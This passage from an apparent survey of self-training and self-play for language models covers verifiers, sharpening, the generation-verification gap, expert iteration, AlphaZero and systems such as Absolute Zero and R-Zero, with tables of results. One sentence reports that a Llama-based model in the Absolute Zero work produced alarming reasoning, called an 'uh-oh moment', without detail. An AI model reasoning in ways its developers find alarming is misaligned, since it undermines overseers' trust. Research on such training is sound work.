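The verifier also adds information that the base model lacked. On the baker's problem, the base model gave the answer 32 six times as often as 22. The answer key identifies 22 as correct, which the model's own probabilities do not. Each verdict carries at most one bit, and when successes are rare, nearly all verdicts are failures that carry much less. Selecting one correct solution from 38,000 attempts gives the model about 15 bits about what to write, but requires generating all of those attempts. STaR's hints provide the same kind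 of information with fewer attempts.

### How common solutions disappear

Barzilai and colleagues also show that a loop can lose a solution that was easy to find. In their example, a model makes two successive choices, each either A or B, and cannot adapt them to the prompt. AA always passes, BB passes on half of the prompts, and mixtures never pass. If the model picks A with probability p each time, an attempt that starts with A succeeds with probability p, and one that starts with B succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. Starting with A is therefore more likely to succeed only if p is above one third. A model that starts at p = 0.3 writes AA in 9% of its attempts, so a few dozen samples would almost certainly include it. Training nevertheless moves the model towards BB, and it remains there, passing on only half of the prompts.

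Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, looked for the point at which real models lose solutions. They used Countdown puzzles because a program can list every solution. Each puzzle gives three or four numbers to combine by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, with 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, some solutions begin "4 ×" and others "5 −". Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning and drew 320 samples for each of 150 problems.

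| | Base model | After 50 steps | After 275 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 28.5% |
| Pass@256 | 22.8% | 59.6% | 38.5% |
| Share of all solutions found | 9.7% | 33.7% | 11.1% |

The model first became able to solve a wider range of problems, then lost most of that gain. Format explains part of the early gain, since less than 3% of the base model's outputs were valid answers. The final model still solved more problems in 256 attempts than the base model did, which is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics. A comparison that starts at step 50 would miss this overall growth and show only the later decline.

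The losses were concentrated at the beginning of the solution. Between steps 50 and 275, the log-probability of tokens up to the first operation fell 16 times as much, per token, as that of later tokens. When Zhou and Li supplied only the first number and operator, the final model's success rate on openings it seldom chose rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. The model from step 50 reached 11.3% in the same test. Training had made the model better at completing these solutions but much less likely to start them.

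This makes effective support depend on the prompt as well as on the number of samples. A solution that is missing from 320 samples may become common once someone supplies its two opening tokens. Zhou and Li also recovered some of the variety without prompting, by blending the weights of the model's later layers with those from step 50. This increased the share of solutions found by 37% with no loss in pass@1. On longer mathematics problems, the opening was still the main bottleneck, but the model had also become worse at completing some alternative solutions.

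### Proofs that no person had written

The experiments so far use small models and problems that people have already solved, but in 2026 AI systems helped solve open problems. In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how far quantum computers can outpace ordinary ones. The Quantum Insider reported in "AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups" (November 2026) that the startup's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the computer scientists the conjecture is named after, wrote in "Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!" (November 2026) that the proof has a certificate from the proof checker Lean and that human experts have gone through it and understood it. Later that month, in "I've been drinking wine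 in my kitchen" (November 2026), he described a new algorithm for finding the set of links that connects a network with the least total weight. The algorithm makes no random choices and runs in time proportional to the size of the network, which settles a problem that had been open for decades. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, who published it, wrote that AI had generated the main ideas.

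Models therefore produce correct mathematics that is not in the human record, so no demonstration can have contained it. Experts can follow the proof of the conjecture, which fits the idea that models combine known steps in new ways. But a proof can be easy to follow even if it was very unlikely to occur to anyone.

It is not known how much of this is due to self-training. Developers routinely use reinforcement learning on checkable problems to make reasoning models, so it probably contributed. But a run that lasts for days can also draw a very large number of samples, which may include solutions that are rare in the model's own distribution. The 100-step example suggests that training matters more as arguments get longer. At 90% reliability per step, a 300-step argument comes out right about twice in 100 trillion attempts, and at 99% it comes out right one time in twenty. A system that checks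 its intermediate results and tries again would depend much less on getting every step right the first time. Running the same research system on the base version of the model, with the same budget, would be the direct test, but outside researchers cannot do this because the model is not public.

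## Whether gains compound or level off

A self-training loop compounds if each round makes the next one more productive. It levels off if the gains shrink as the remaining room for improvement shrinks. Distinguishing the two requires measuring the gain in each of several rounds on the same test, averaged over several training runs. Strozzi also counts a loop as compounding if the trained model, with its usual number of attempts, outscores the starting model given a very large number of attempts. The two criteria can disagree, since a loop's gains can shrink from round to round while the trained model still meets Strozzi's criterion.

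Whether gains appear to compound or level off also depends on the scale used to measure them. In the reward-weighted loop described earlier, every round multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. On a problem that the base model solves 1% of the time, this adds 1.7 percentage points in the first round, 24 in the fifth and 11 in the seventh. The gains grow and then shrink even though the multiplier stays the same. A percentage must eventually level off because it cannot pass 100. Compounding would be easier to recognise on a scale with no upper limit, such as the length of the sums a model can add.

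### A fixed share of the headroom

The simplest model of levelling off assumes that each round closes the same share, s, of the distance between the current score and a ceiling, C. If the starting score is A, the score after k rounds is

C − (C − A)(1 − s)^k

With a start of 40%, a ceiling of 80% and a share of one half, the scores are 60%, 70%, 75% and 77.5%.

This curve closely fits the results of Costello and colleagues. For Gemma-2-2B on GSM8K, a ceiling of 57.8% and a share of two thirds reproduce the scores after all four rounds to within 0.3 points. The larger Gemma-2-9B rose from 66.4% to 81.1%, then 82.3% and 82.4%. A ceiling of 82.4% and a share of 92% reproduce those scores to within 0.1 points. These good fits are not strong evidence for the curve, because it has two adjustable numbers and only three or four scores to match.

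Before any self-training, Gemma-2-2B could solve 76.0% of the problems at least once in 20 attempts. With repeated self-training, its single-attempt score seems to level off at 57.8%, well short of reliably solving every problem it could sometimes solve at the start. The range of problems the base model could solve therefore cannot explain why the gains stopped.

### The generation-verification gap

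One explanation is that a model runs out of mistakes it can recognise. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the *generation-verification gap* as the change in accuracy when a model filters its outputs by its own judgement. If 60% of a model's answers are correct, and 64% of the answers it approves are correct, the gap is 4 percentage points. The relative gap divides the improvement on each problem by the largest improvement possible on that problem, so going from 60% to 64% on one problem gives 4/40, or 10%.

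Song and colleagues measured the gap in Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had not been instruction-tuned. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. When the models gave a short justification followed by a score out of ten, the relative gap on GSM8K grew roughly with the logarithm of pretraining compute. In the Qwen-1.5 family it rose from −0.1% at 0.5 billion parameters to 15.0% at 72 billion, though it was smaller at 7 billion than at 4 billion. The absolute gap showed no such trend; a stronger model is a better judge, but it also makes fewer mistakes, and those are harder to spot.

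The gap also depends on the task. On factual questions it was close to zero even for large models, probably because checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. On small sudoku puzzles only the largest models had a substantial gap, but it was sometimes very large. Qwen-2-72B solved 9% of the puzzles, but 26% of the solutions it approved were correct.

Song and colleagues then repeated the loop with four Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model from 7 to 72 billion parameters. This is partly because the same filter has an effect only the first time it is applied, so further gains require better judgement.

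*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) models this with a pair of equations. The gap drives improvement in both solving and verifying, but solving improves faster, so the gap closes exponentially, shrinking by a fixed share each round. Suppose the gap starts at 12 points and solving improves by three points for every point verifying gains. Solving then levels off after gaining about 18 points and verifying after gaining about 6, as the gap approaches zero.

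The levelling off follows from the paper's assumption that the model's ability to solve problems improves faster than its ability to verify solutions. If both improved equally fast, the gap between them would stay open and the gains would continue at a steady rate. If verifying improved faster, the gap would widen and the gains would compound.

### Sharpening

A model cannot gain information about the world by processing its own outputs. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that it can still improve without outside feedback because some of the information it already contains is hard to extract. Suppose a model begins an answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A it has ten equally likely continuations, while after B it writes the same one 90% of the time. Choosing the most probable token at each step leads to an answer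 with probability 0.06, but the most probable whole answer begins with B and has probability 0.36. A model can easily compute the probability of a given answer, but finding the most probable one can require an impractically long search.

*Sharpening* means training a model to give the answers it rates highest. The simplest version, best-of-n selection, samples n answers to each prompt and trains the model on the one with the highest probability under the base model. After training, the model can produce in one attempt the kind of answer that used to take n attempts to find.

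The number of samples needed depends on a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the most probable answer. If that probability is 0.01 on every prompt, the coefficient is 100. If it is one in a billion on just one prompt in a thousand, the coefficient exceeds a million. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that draws the same number of samples for every prompt needs a total number of samples proportional to this coefficient. Simple fine-tuning comes close to that minimum, provided the model can represent the best-of-n distribution. Reinforcement learning with an exploration bonus can avoid the dependence on coverage, but only if the most probable answer is more probable than the second by a fixed factor. The clearest example of this is a simplified model with fixed features.

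The theorems concern the most probable answer, which may not be correct. In the baker's problem, the base model's most common answer is 32, which is wrong, so a loop that rewards the most common answer would train the model to answer 32 every time. More rounds would not help, because exact sharpening raises every probability to a power and rescales, which never changes their order. The base model therefore already determines which answer the loop ends on.

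In the experiments, training on the most probable of 50 answers raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 19% on MATH and 2% on GSM8K, relative to always choosing the most probable token. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each training run, so they are somewhat inflated. Selecting by probability could also do harm, because it sometimes favoured short answers that left out the working.

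### Why loops stall

Song and colleagues suggest that loops stall because the outputs become less diverse. In their experiments, repeated rounds raised pass@k for small k and lowered it for large k, perhaps because the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and converged on wrong ones. This loss of diversity disappeared when they filtered a 7-billion-parameter model's answers by checking them against the true solutions. It returned when a 72-billion-parameter model judged the answers instead, since that model also accepted some wrong ones.

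These tests explain the loss of diversity better than the stalling, since a loop can evidently stall with no measurable loss of diversity. In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B's pass@20 stayed at about 83% from the first round to the fourth, while the gain in pass@1 per round fell from 10.6 points to 0.7.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from logic puzzles in which every character either always lies or always tells the truth, and the model must work out who does which. Gemma 3 4B, trained on its own verdicts, improved from 31.0% to 40.7% after one round, 43.3% after two and 44.1% after three. The last gain is smaller than the variation between repeated tests, and the researchers had tried several filter settings. When one or two rounds of training on its own verdicts were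 followed by a single round with the true answers, the model reached about 53%. The same model could still learn a good deal more from the puzzles, so the plateau near 44% came from the quality of the verdicts.

Better verdicts can raise that plateau. When Gemma 3 12B criticised and revised its own answers over several turns, training on the results brought it to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% for training with true answers. Song and colleagues found that model size makes no difference to how quickly loops stall, but size can still affect the level at which they stall.

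Other work also finds early plateaus. *ImProver 2* (2026) describes a model that learns to restructure mathematical proofs from its own filtered attempts. The model improved mostly in the first two or three rounds, then levelled off or got worse. The paper attributes this to saturation, because later rounds turned up few new changes once the model had learned the most common and productive ones. In theory, though, the plateau can be higher. Yang and colleagues describe an analysis called RL-STaR, which proves that STaR converges to an optimal model if the pretrained model is good enough, even when some faulty reasoning gets into the data.

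### An exact verifier and no teacher

Strozzi's experiment rules out imperfect verdicts as an explanation. Its model, a compressed version of Qwen3-4B, must infer a small text-editing program from examples. If "Zoe Lee" becomes "L" and "Al Roy" becomes "R", the program extracts the first letter of the surname. An interpreter runs each proposed program and checks its output exactly. The experiment uses no larger model.

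To create a task, software samples a random program and runs it on names, dates, email addresses or codes. The model sees two input-output pairs, and the rest stay hidden. In each round, the model writes programs for new tasks, the interpreter filters out those that fail on the hidden examples, and the next model trains only on the programs that remain from that round. The program that generated a task never serves as a training target. The two test sets of 200 tasks differ in difficulty, with programs of up to three building blocks in the easy set and up to four in the hard set. The starting model had already trained on tasks with up to three building blocks.

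Strozzi ran two rounds of self-training, four times over.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in pass@8, first round | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Average gain in pass@8, second round | 1.9 points | 2.8 points |
| Pass@8, starting model | 46.0% | 38.0% |
| Pass@8 after two rounds, one run | 53.0% | 46.0% |
| Pass@64, starting model | 68.0% | 57.5% |
| Pass@64 after two rounds, one run | 61.5% | 52.5% |

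The average gain shrank on both sets, though not every run showed this clearly. The original run, tested on six different divisions of the examples, had seemed to speed up on the hard tasks, with gains of 3.2 and then 3.9 points. Strozzi attributes this to chance in that one run. On the division used for the table, the same run solved 76, 84 and then 92 of the hard tasks, gaining eight each time.

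The result for reach is firmer, since the starting model overtook the trained one at 64 attempts in all four runs and on both test sets. On the easy tasks, going from 8 attempts to 64 raised the starting model's score by 22 points and the trained model's by only 8.5. Training had made some rare solutions common and others rarer, an effect similar to the one debated in reinforcement learning over pass@k. The number of distinct correct programs per solved task in the training data rose from 2.79 to 4.05, so diverse training data did not guarantee broad coverage. Because the interpreter is exact, wrong answers that were approved cannot be the only cause of lost coverage.

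Strozzi concludes that self-training "amplifies but does not compound", but notes that the experiment covers only two rounds, one model and one small programming language, and that four runs are too few for a reliable margin of error. Strozzi also notes that a different kind of feedback might give a different result, because the interpreter rewards only correct programs that the model already writes, and nothing encourages exploration.

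The paper is inconsistent about how much the lack of compounding proves. It first argues that the design would not have prevented compounding, but later says that the loop had no mechanism to produce it. The later statement seems more accurate, because the tasks were new each round but no harder than before.

### A loop that improved for seven rounds

Some loops improve for longer. *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) gives a model only a list of topics, such as college mathematics. The model writes a question with a worked solution and an answer. It then solves the question again from scratch, and once more after rephrasing it. A program discards the question unless the answers agree. The program also discards questions for which every attempt by the current model matches the answer written with the question.

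The training uses two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. The student receives only the question and writes a solution. The teacher also receives the earlier worked solution, and the student learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at each point in the student's solution. After every update, the teacher's weights move 5% of the way towards the student's, so they are a running average of the student's recent weights.

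On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, Google's Gemma 4 E2B started at 37.5%. It reached 43.1% after three rounds and 47.7% after seven, then scored 46.2% after both twelve and twenty. This loop also levelled off, but later than the others.

The amount of training in a round varies, however. Each round here used 285 questions, so seven rounds used about as many examples as one round of the experiment by Costello and colleagues. Repetition probably still helped, since seven rounds of 57 questions reached 43.8%, slightly more than three rounds of 285, with less than half as many questions in total.

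Averaging the student's weights into the teacher made the largest difference. When the teacher copied the student's latest weights instead, the score reached only 38.1%. Sick and colleagues explain that without averaging, one bad batch immediately distorts the targets for the next, so errors can build on each other. Fresh problems seem to matter less, since a related method that used human-written questions with the model's own answers reached 45.9%.

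This loop also has no explicit exploration bonus, so exploration remains largely untested here. NVIDIA's model also kept improving during a long training run with reference resets, but the run changed too many things at once to isolate a cause.

The MMLU scores come from a model that answers without writing out reasoning. When it could reason first, the same model scored 69.9% before self-training and 71.1% after. Much of the MMLU gain therefore looks like sharpening in a broad sense, in which the model learns to give immediately answers it could already reach with more computation. Sharpening of this kind cannot explain every gain, because the model's GSM8K score rose from 72.7% to 80.9% even with reasoning. Sick and colleagues say the method can only amplify existing knowledge, but they do not report pass@k, which would help test that claim.

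### Adding harder problems

The fixed-share model can be extended to include a supply of harder problems. Suppose a model has 400 unsolved problems within its reach, and each round it learns to solve half of those that remain. The table shows how many new problems it solves per round under four assumptions about supply.

| New problems within reach after each round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Long run |
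|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 13 | 400 in total |
| 100 | 200 | 150 | 125 | 113 | 106 | 100 per round |
| 0.5 for each problem just solved | 200 | 150 | 113 | 84 | 63 | 800 in total |
| 1.2 for each problem just solved | 200 | 220 | 242 | 266 | 293 | 10% more each round |

A steady supply of solvable problems keeps the loop going, but gains compound only if each solved problem brings more than one new problem within reach. If r is the number of new problems per solved one, and each round solves a share s of those within reach, each round's gain is the previous round's multiplied by 1 − s(1 − r). Gains shrink if r is below 1, stay constant if it equals 1 and grow if it is above 1.

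The second and third rows are identical for two rounds, although one loop continues indefinitely and the other stops at 800. Two rounds of shrinking gains, as in Strozzi's experiment, therefore cannot show whether a loop will stop. A longer series on a fixed set of tasks would not show this either, because a fixed set has no harder problems for the model to start solving as it improves.

The arithmetic experiments of Lee and colleagues come closest to the last row. Their models also learned to copy strings, starting with at most 10 digits and reaching more than 120 after about 100 rounds. The schedule added one digit per round, so this steady pace is not by itself evidence of compounding. But the researchers also found that training on harder examples sped up later progress, in some cases making the length the models could handle grow exponentially over the rounds. Pretrained models sped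 up more than models trained from scratch.

These tasks are unusually well suited to repeated self-training, because a program can automatically generate a longer sum or string and the same procedure solves it. Somebody has to write harder programming or mathematics problems, and solving them often takes a new idea.

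## Self-play and problems the model sets itself

In *self-play*, copies of a model compete with each other, set each other problems or judge each other's work. In a two-player game, a model that trains against a copy of itself faces a stronger opponent every time it improves, so the problems get harder automatically. Game-playing programs have passed human level this way, starting with only the rules. More recently, researchers have tried to get the same effect in language models by having them write their own problems.

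### Expert iteration

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) combines self-play with imitation in a method called *expert iteration*. The method pairs a fast neural network, which gives each legal move a probability, with a slower search program that looks ahead. Each round has four steps.

1. The network plays against itself, which produces positions to learn from.
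2. In each position, the search explores possible continuations, guided by the network's probabilities, and usually settles on better moves than the network would.
3. A new network learns to imitate the search.
4. The new network takes over guiding the search, which makes the search stronger.

Step 3 is ordinary behaviour cloning, except that the demonstrator is a search program instead of a person.

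Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of a board with a chain of stones. For every move, their search ran 10,000 simulated games. Leaving out one refinement, it chose moves within the simulations by the highest value of

average result + c·√(ln N / n) + w·π / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of simulations that have tried the move, N is the number that have reached the position, π is the network's probability for the move, and c and w are constants. The second term is larger for moves that have been tried less often. The third is a bonus that increases with the network's probability for the move and shrinks as n grows. With w = 100, the value in the Hex experiments, a move with a network probability of 0.5 starts with a bonus of 50, which falls to 0.05 after 999 simulations have tried it.

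The new network learns to match the share of simulations that went to each move. If the old network gave a move a probability of 0.01 and the search spent 6,000 of its 10,000 simulations on it, exact imitation makes the move 60 times as probable in one round. The search also tries every legal move in the current position at least once, even if the network gives it almost no chance. This takes little computation on a 9-by-9 board, which has at most 81 legal moves, but a language model cannot try every possible solution to a problem.

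A network that had learned from an unguided search played about as well as that search. When the network guided the search, the guided search won 97% of its games against the unguided one. Doubling the unguided search's simulations instead, which takes about as much extra time as using the network, gave a win rate of only 56%. In later rounds, the networks comfortably outplayed the searches from earlier rounds, even though a network alone doesn't look ahead. The final system won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, with 10,000 simulations per move on each side. It was apparently still improving when training stopped.

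### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind independently developed the same method for the board game Go. Its program AlphaGo Zero used no human games, yet became stronger than the earlier AlphaGo, whose network had first learned to predict human experts' moves from 30 million positions. Anthony and colleagues estimate that training AlphaGo Zero took about 100,000 times as much computation as training their own program. AlphaGo Zero's network had 79 layers. It suggested moves and also estimated who would win from each position, so the search did not have to play simulated games to the end. DeepMind added random noise to the network's suggestions so that the search could try any move, and adopted a new version of the network only if it beat the current one.

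AlphaZero extended the method from Go to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It reached superhuman play in all three games from random starting weights, as Kong, Ram and Yu recount in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026).

Board games suit this method unusually well because the rules determine the winner exactly, so the system cannot gain by fooling a judge. But exact judging does not guarantee steady gains. Strozzi's program interpreter was just as exact, and the average gains in that experiment still shrank in the second round.

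Search is a reliable way to improve on the network. In the self-judging loops that Song and colleagues studied, the generation-verification gap closed within two or three rounds. But in expert iteration, a better network also improves the search, so the search can keep outperforming the network. Each round can gain at most the difference between the two, and how much of that gain the new network keeps depends on how accurately it imitates the search.

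The opponent in self-play is a copy of the player, so the two also stay evenly matched as they improve. A player that trains against a fixed opponent may soon win every game, and the results then no longer show which moves were good. A player that trains against its copy could learn to exploit that copy's particular weaknesses, but Anthony and colleagues argue that search prevents this because it considers several replies to each move.

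### Strong play without perfect play

These advantages do not guarantee perfect play. Kong and colleagues trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp, two games for which an exact solver can identify the best moves. In Chomp, players take turns picking a square from a grid and removing it along with everything below and to the right of it, and whoever has to take the poisoned top-left corner loses. For comparison, the researchers trained a second version that also learned from the solver's answers. Each version played 60 games against itself in each setting.

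| Game | Best moves, self-play only | Best moves, with solver's answers | Perfect games, self-play only | Perfect games, with solver's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | 60.9% | 94.8% | 0 | 34 |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | 47.4% | 100% | 0 | 60 |

In Chomp, the self-play version played the winning side without error in the sample games on square boards, but on both rectangular boards it made its first mistake on the opening move. Square boards, unlike rectangular ones, have an easy winning strategy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves two equal arms, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm.

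The same kind of network could play perfect games on the 10-by-11 board once it had the solver's answers, so its capacity was not the obstacle. Kong and colleagues suggest that the problem was the training signal. A network that misjudges a position misdirects the search, and the next network trains on the results of that search, so an error can persist from one network to the next. But the researchers kept the search budget fixed, so more search might have corrected some of these errors.

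### Self-play towards a fixed set of answers

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) applies the idea of an improving opponent to language models. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as contrasting target responses with those of earlier versions of the model. Training makes the target responses more probable relative to the model's own.

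If people wrote the targets, the model can improve only until it matches them. Suppose the model already answers "7 × 8 =" as people do, with 56 in 90% of cases and 54 in 8%. In 7.2% of comparisons the target is 54 and the model's answer is 56, and in another 7.2% it is the other way round. The effects of these comparisons cancel, so training no longer changes the model and the human mistakes remain. A model that always answered 56 would get worse, because every disagreement with the targets would push it towards a mistake. In Hex or Go, the rules determine the winner, so a player can keep improving after it has surpassed every human.

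### Absolute Zero

A language model that sets its own problems needs some way to check its answers, as the rules of a game determine who wins. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses Python for this. One model both proposes and solves problems, each involving a program, an input and the resulting output. For example, a program that doubles a number and adds 3 turns 4 into 11. The model can practise on these problems in three ways.

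| Task | What the model receives | What it must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input 4 | The output, 11 |
| Abduction | The program and the output 11 | An input that produces 11 |
| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs, and a short description | A program that also works on hidden examples |

For deduction and abduction problems, the model writes a program and an input, and Python computes the output. For induction problems, the model takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description. Software rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs when run twice. It then runs code to check the solutions, so the model doesn't have to solve a problem before setting it.

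The model also earns a reward for proposing problems of useful difficulty. It attempts each problem several times, and if a share s of the attempts succeeds, the reward for proposing it is

1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

If the model makes eight attempts at a problem and solves it with probability p each time, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸. This is 0.07 when p is 1%, peaks at 0.65 when p is 26%, and falls to 0.10 when p is 90%. The reward therefore favours problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves. As the model improves, old problems earn less and harder ones earn more, so the difficulty rises as it would against an improving opponent.

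Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on programming and mathematics problems written by people. The version based on Qwen2.5-7B-Coder rose from 56.6% to 61.6% in programming and from 23.9% to 39.1% in mathematics. Its combined average of 50.4% was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. This comparison somewhat favors Absolute Zero, because most of the other models had trained on only one of the two subjects. The best model trained on mathematics scored 45.8% in that subject, compared with Absolute Zero's 39.1%.

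Larger models gained more. The combined average rose by 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, about 10 for the 7-billion and 13.2 for the 14-billion. On tasks similar to the training problems, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 steps while the larger ones kept improving. A version based on Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points and occasionally produced reasoning that alarmed the researchers, who called this an "uh-oh moment".

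### Answers without an executor

Most problems don't ask for the output of a program, so their labels have to come from somewhere else. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts two copies of one model in different roles: a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the label, whether or not it is correct. The challenger gets a higher reward for questions on which the solver is uncertain, but these are also the questions whose labels are least reliable.

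*R-Zero* reports that Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 7.5 in general reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter version gained 3.8 points in general reasoning after three iterations. The gains seem to end early, though. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) repeated the method as a baseline in *J-Zero*, and its scores peaked after two iterations and then fell.

Other replications found similar results in mathematics but different side effects. In *G-Zero*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that R-Zero lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's score on a strict test of following instructions from 43.1% to 37.6%. Chu and colleagues found that the score on the same measure rose from 46.4% to 50.5%. The training set-ups differed, so it is unclear whether the method itself harms this ability.

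Another way to get labels is to decide on the answer before writing the problem. *LONGZERO* (Wan and Chen, 2026) uses this approach to train models to find facts scattered across long texts. The model writes a short list of fictional facts, with questions and answers, then expands the facts into eight documents, so it can label the questions without working out the answers from the long text. A program keeps only the questions that the model answers correctly on some attempts but not all. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 18% of the questions passed this filter. The model answered 69% correctly every time and failed the remaining 13% every time, often because two documents contradicted each other. Training raised its average score on five benchmarks from 54.7% to 57.4%, a slightly larger gain than from training on problems built from existing texts.

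### Open-ended writing

An essay or a piece of advice has no answer to compute or vote on. Huang, Liu and colleagues replace the verdict with a measure of how much a hint changes the model's answer. One model, the proposer, writes a request and a hint. A second, the generator, responds first without the hint and then with it. The measure is the average, over the tokens of the first response, of

ln P(token | request) − ln P(token | request, hint)

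If the hint halves the probability of every token, the value is ln 2, or 0.69. The proposer's reward increases with this value and decreases for long hints and repetitive requests. The generator then learns by direct preference optimisation to favour the response it wrote with the hint, so that it can later produce similar responses without one. This second stage uses only the half of the pairs with the lower values, because a hint that changes a response drastically may give away the solution.

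A misleading hint also changes a response, so the measure cannot establish that responses written with hints are usually better, and the paper's guarantee of improvement holds only if they are. The gains were small. Over two rounds, Qwen3-8B-Base's average score rose from 34.0% to 35.0% and then 35.4%, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rose from 42.8% to 43.1% and then 43.9%. The researchers write that the improvements compound, but only Llama's gain was larger in the second round, and two rounds are too few to tell whether the improvements compound.

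Chu and colleagues train a judge along with the challenger and the solver. To keep the judge from learning from its own scores, they give it pairs of responses in which one should be better because of how it was produced. In some pairs, the solver's response should be better than the challenger's, since only the solver has been trained to answer. In others, a response assembled from solutions to subtasks should be better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

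The researchers checked these assumptions by asking Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the responses. In pairs of the first type, it preferred the solver's response 88% of the time at the start and about 66% later, as the tasks became harder. In pairs of the second type, it preferred the assembled response only 21% of the time in the first iteration, so most of those labels were probably wrong. That share passed 50% in the fourth iteration and eventually reached 70% to 80%.

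Scores nevertheless improved through all ten iterations. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the average rose from 44.9% to 54.4% on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended tasks. With a frozen judge, progress was similar for three iterations and then levelled off at 52.7% and 16.4. Training the judge therefore raised the plateau or at least delayed it, but training with a frozen judge produced more than half of the improvement on both kinds of task.

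### Teaching a language model from search

Molfetta and colleagues applied expert iteration to language models indirectly. They trained search programs by self-play on four board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. Software then turned the searches into written explanations that compare a chosen move with an alternative and trace the consequences of each. A language model was trained on text it generated while choosing moves, and a frozen copy that was given the explanation supplied the target probability for each next token.

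Training only on the games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 24.1% to 36.6%. Most of this gain did not depend on search, since the same training with explanations from a simple rule-based player raised the average to 33.9%. Search may account for the remaining 2.7 points. In Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched off, the difference between the two sources of explanations was 0.4 points, and Llama-3.1-8B did not improve in mathematics with either. Much of Qwen3-4B-Base's gain may therefore come from practice in working through a problem and stating a final answer, which a base model has had little training to do.

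### What still comes from people

All the language models above had trained on human text before self-play began, although several of these systems have "zero" in their names. The models could already read, write programs and solve some mathematics. Most of the systems also use other human-derived material.

| System | Human-derived material besides the pretrained model |
|---|---|
| SPIN | Prompts and target responses from an existing dataset |
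| Absolute Zero | Python, the three task formats and an optional first program that returns its input unchanged |
| R-Zero | Instructions for writing questions |
| LongZero | Detailed instructions, plus text formats and common nouns from a public dataset |
| G-Zero | A written list of task types, such as emails, travel plans and poems |
| J-Zero | An existing reward model, trained on preference data that people helped curate, as the first judge |
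| Search distillation | The rules of the board games and templates for the explanations |

Human text can also be necessary during self-play. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes small interactive worlds as programs, such as puzzles with several turns, and then learns to solve them. Before writing each one, it reads passages drawn from about 15,000 documents on mathematics and science. A diversity score divided by the number of worlds was 0.68 with these documents and 0.04 without them. At 0.04, 100 worlds have about as much variety as four completely different ones. This training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average on eight benchmarks from 50.2% to 58.3%, compared with 53.0% for the best fixed set of training worlds. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a search agent without human-written questions, but it still relies on an external search environment for information.

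In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) also remove the pretrained model, starting two networks from random weights. The generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language, and the learner trains to predict their output one byte at a time. The generator earns a reward when training on a program's output would move the learner's parameters in the direction they have recently been moving. An output the learner has mastered produces almost no change, and the changes from random noise should point in no consistent direction, so neither should earn much reward. Rewarding difficulty would fail because random bytes are always hard to predict and teach the learner nothing.

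The generator found programs for geometric sequences by round 256 and for Fibonacci numbers by round 512. The researchers found neither among 164 million programs drawn at random. The learner's predictions of real text, images, speech and music improved steadily with more computation, although it never trained on any of them. It also learned to infer simple tasks, such as reversing a string, from examples. Training on artificial grammars designed by people worked better for text and code, but worse for images and sound.

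Natural data still had a small role, since the researchers used web text and DNA sequences to choose training settings such as the learning rate. The models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so the results may not carry over to large ones. Cowsik and colleagues also point out that a model can learn general patterns, such as repetition and nesting, from self-generated programs, but not facts about a particular world. A model trained only this way could not learn the meaning of an English word or the capital of France.

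## Semantic drift in bootstrapping systems before deep learning

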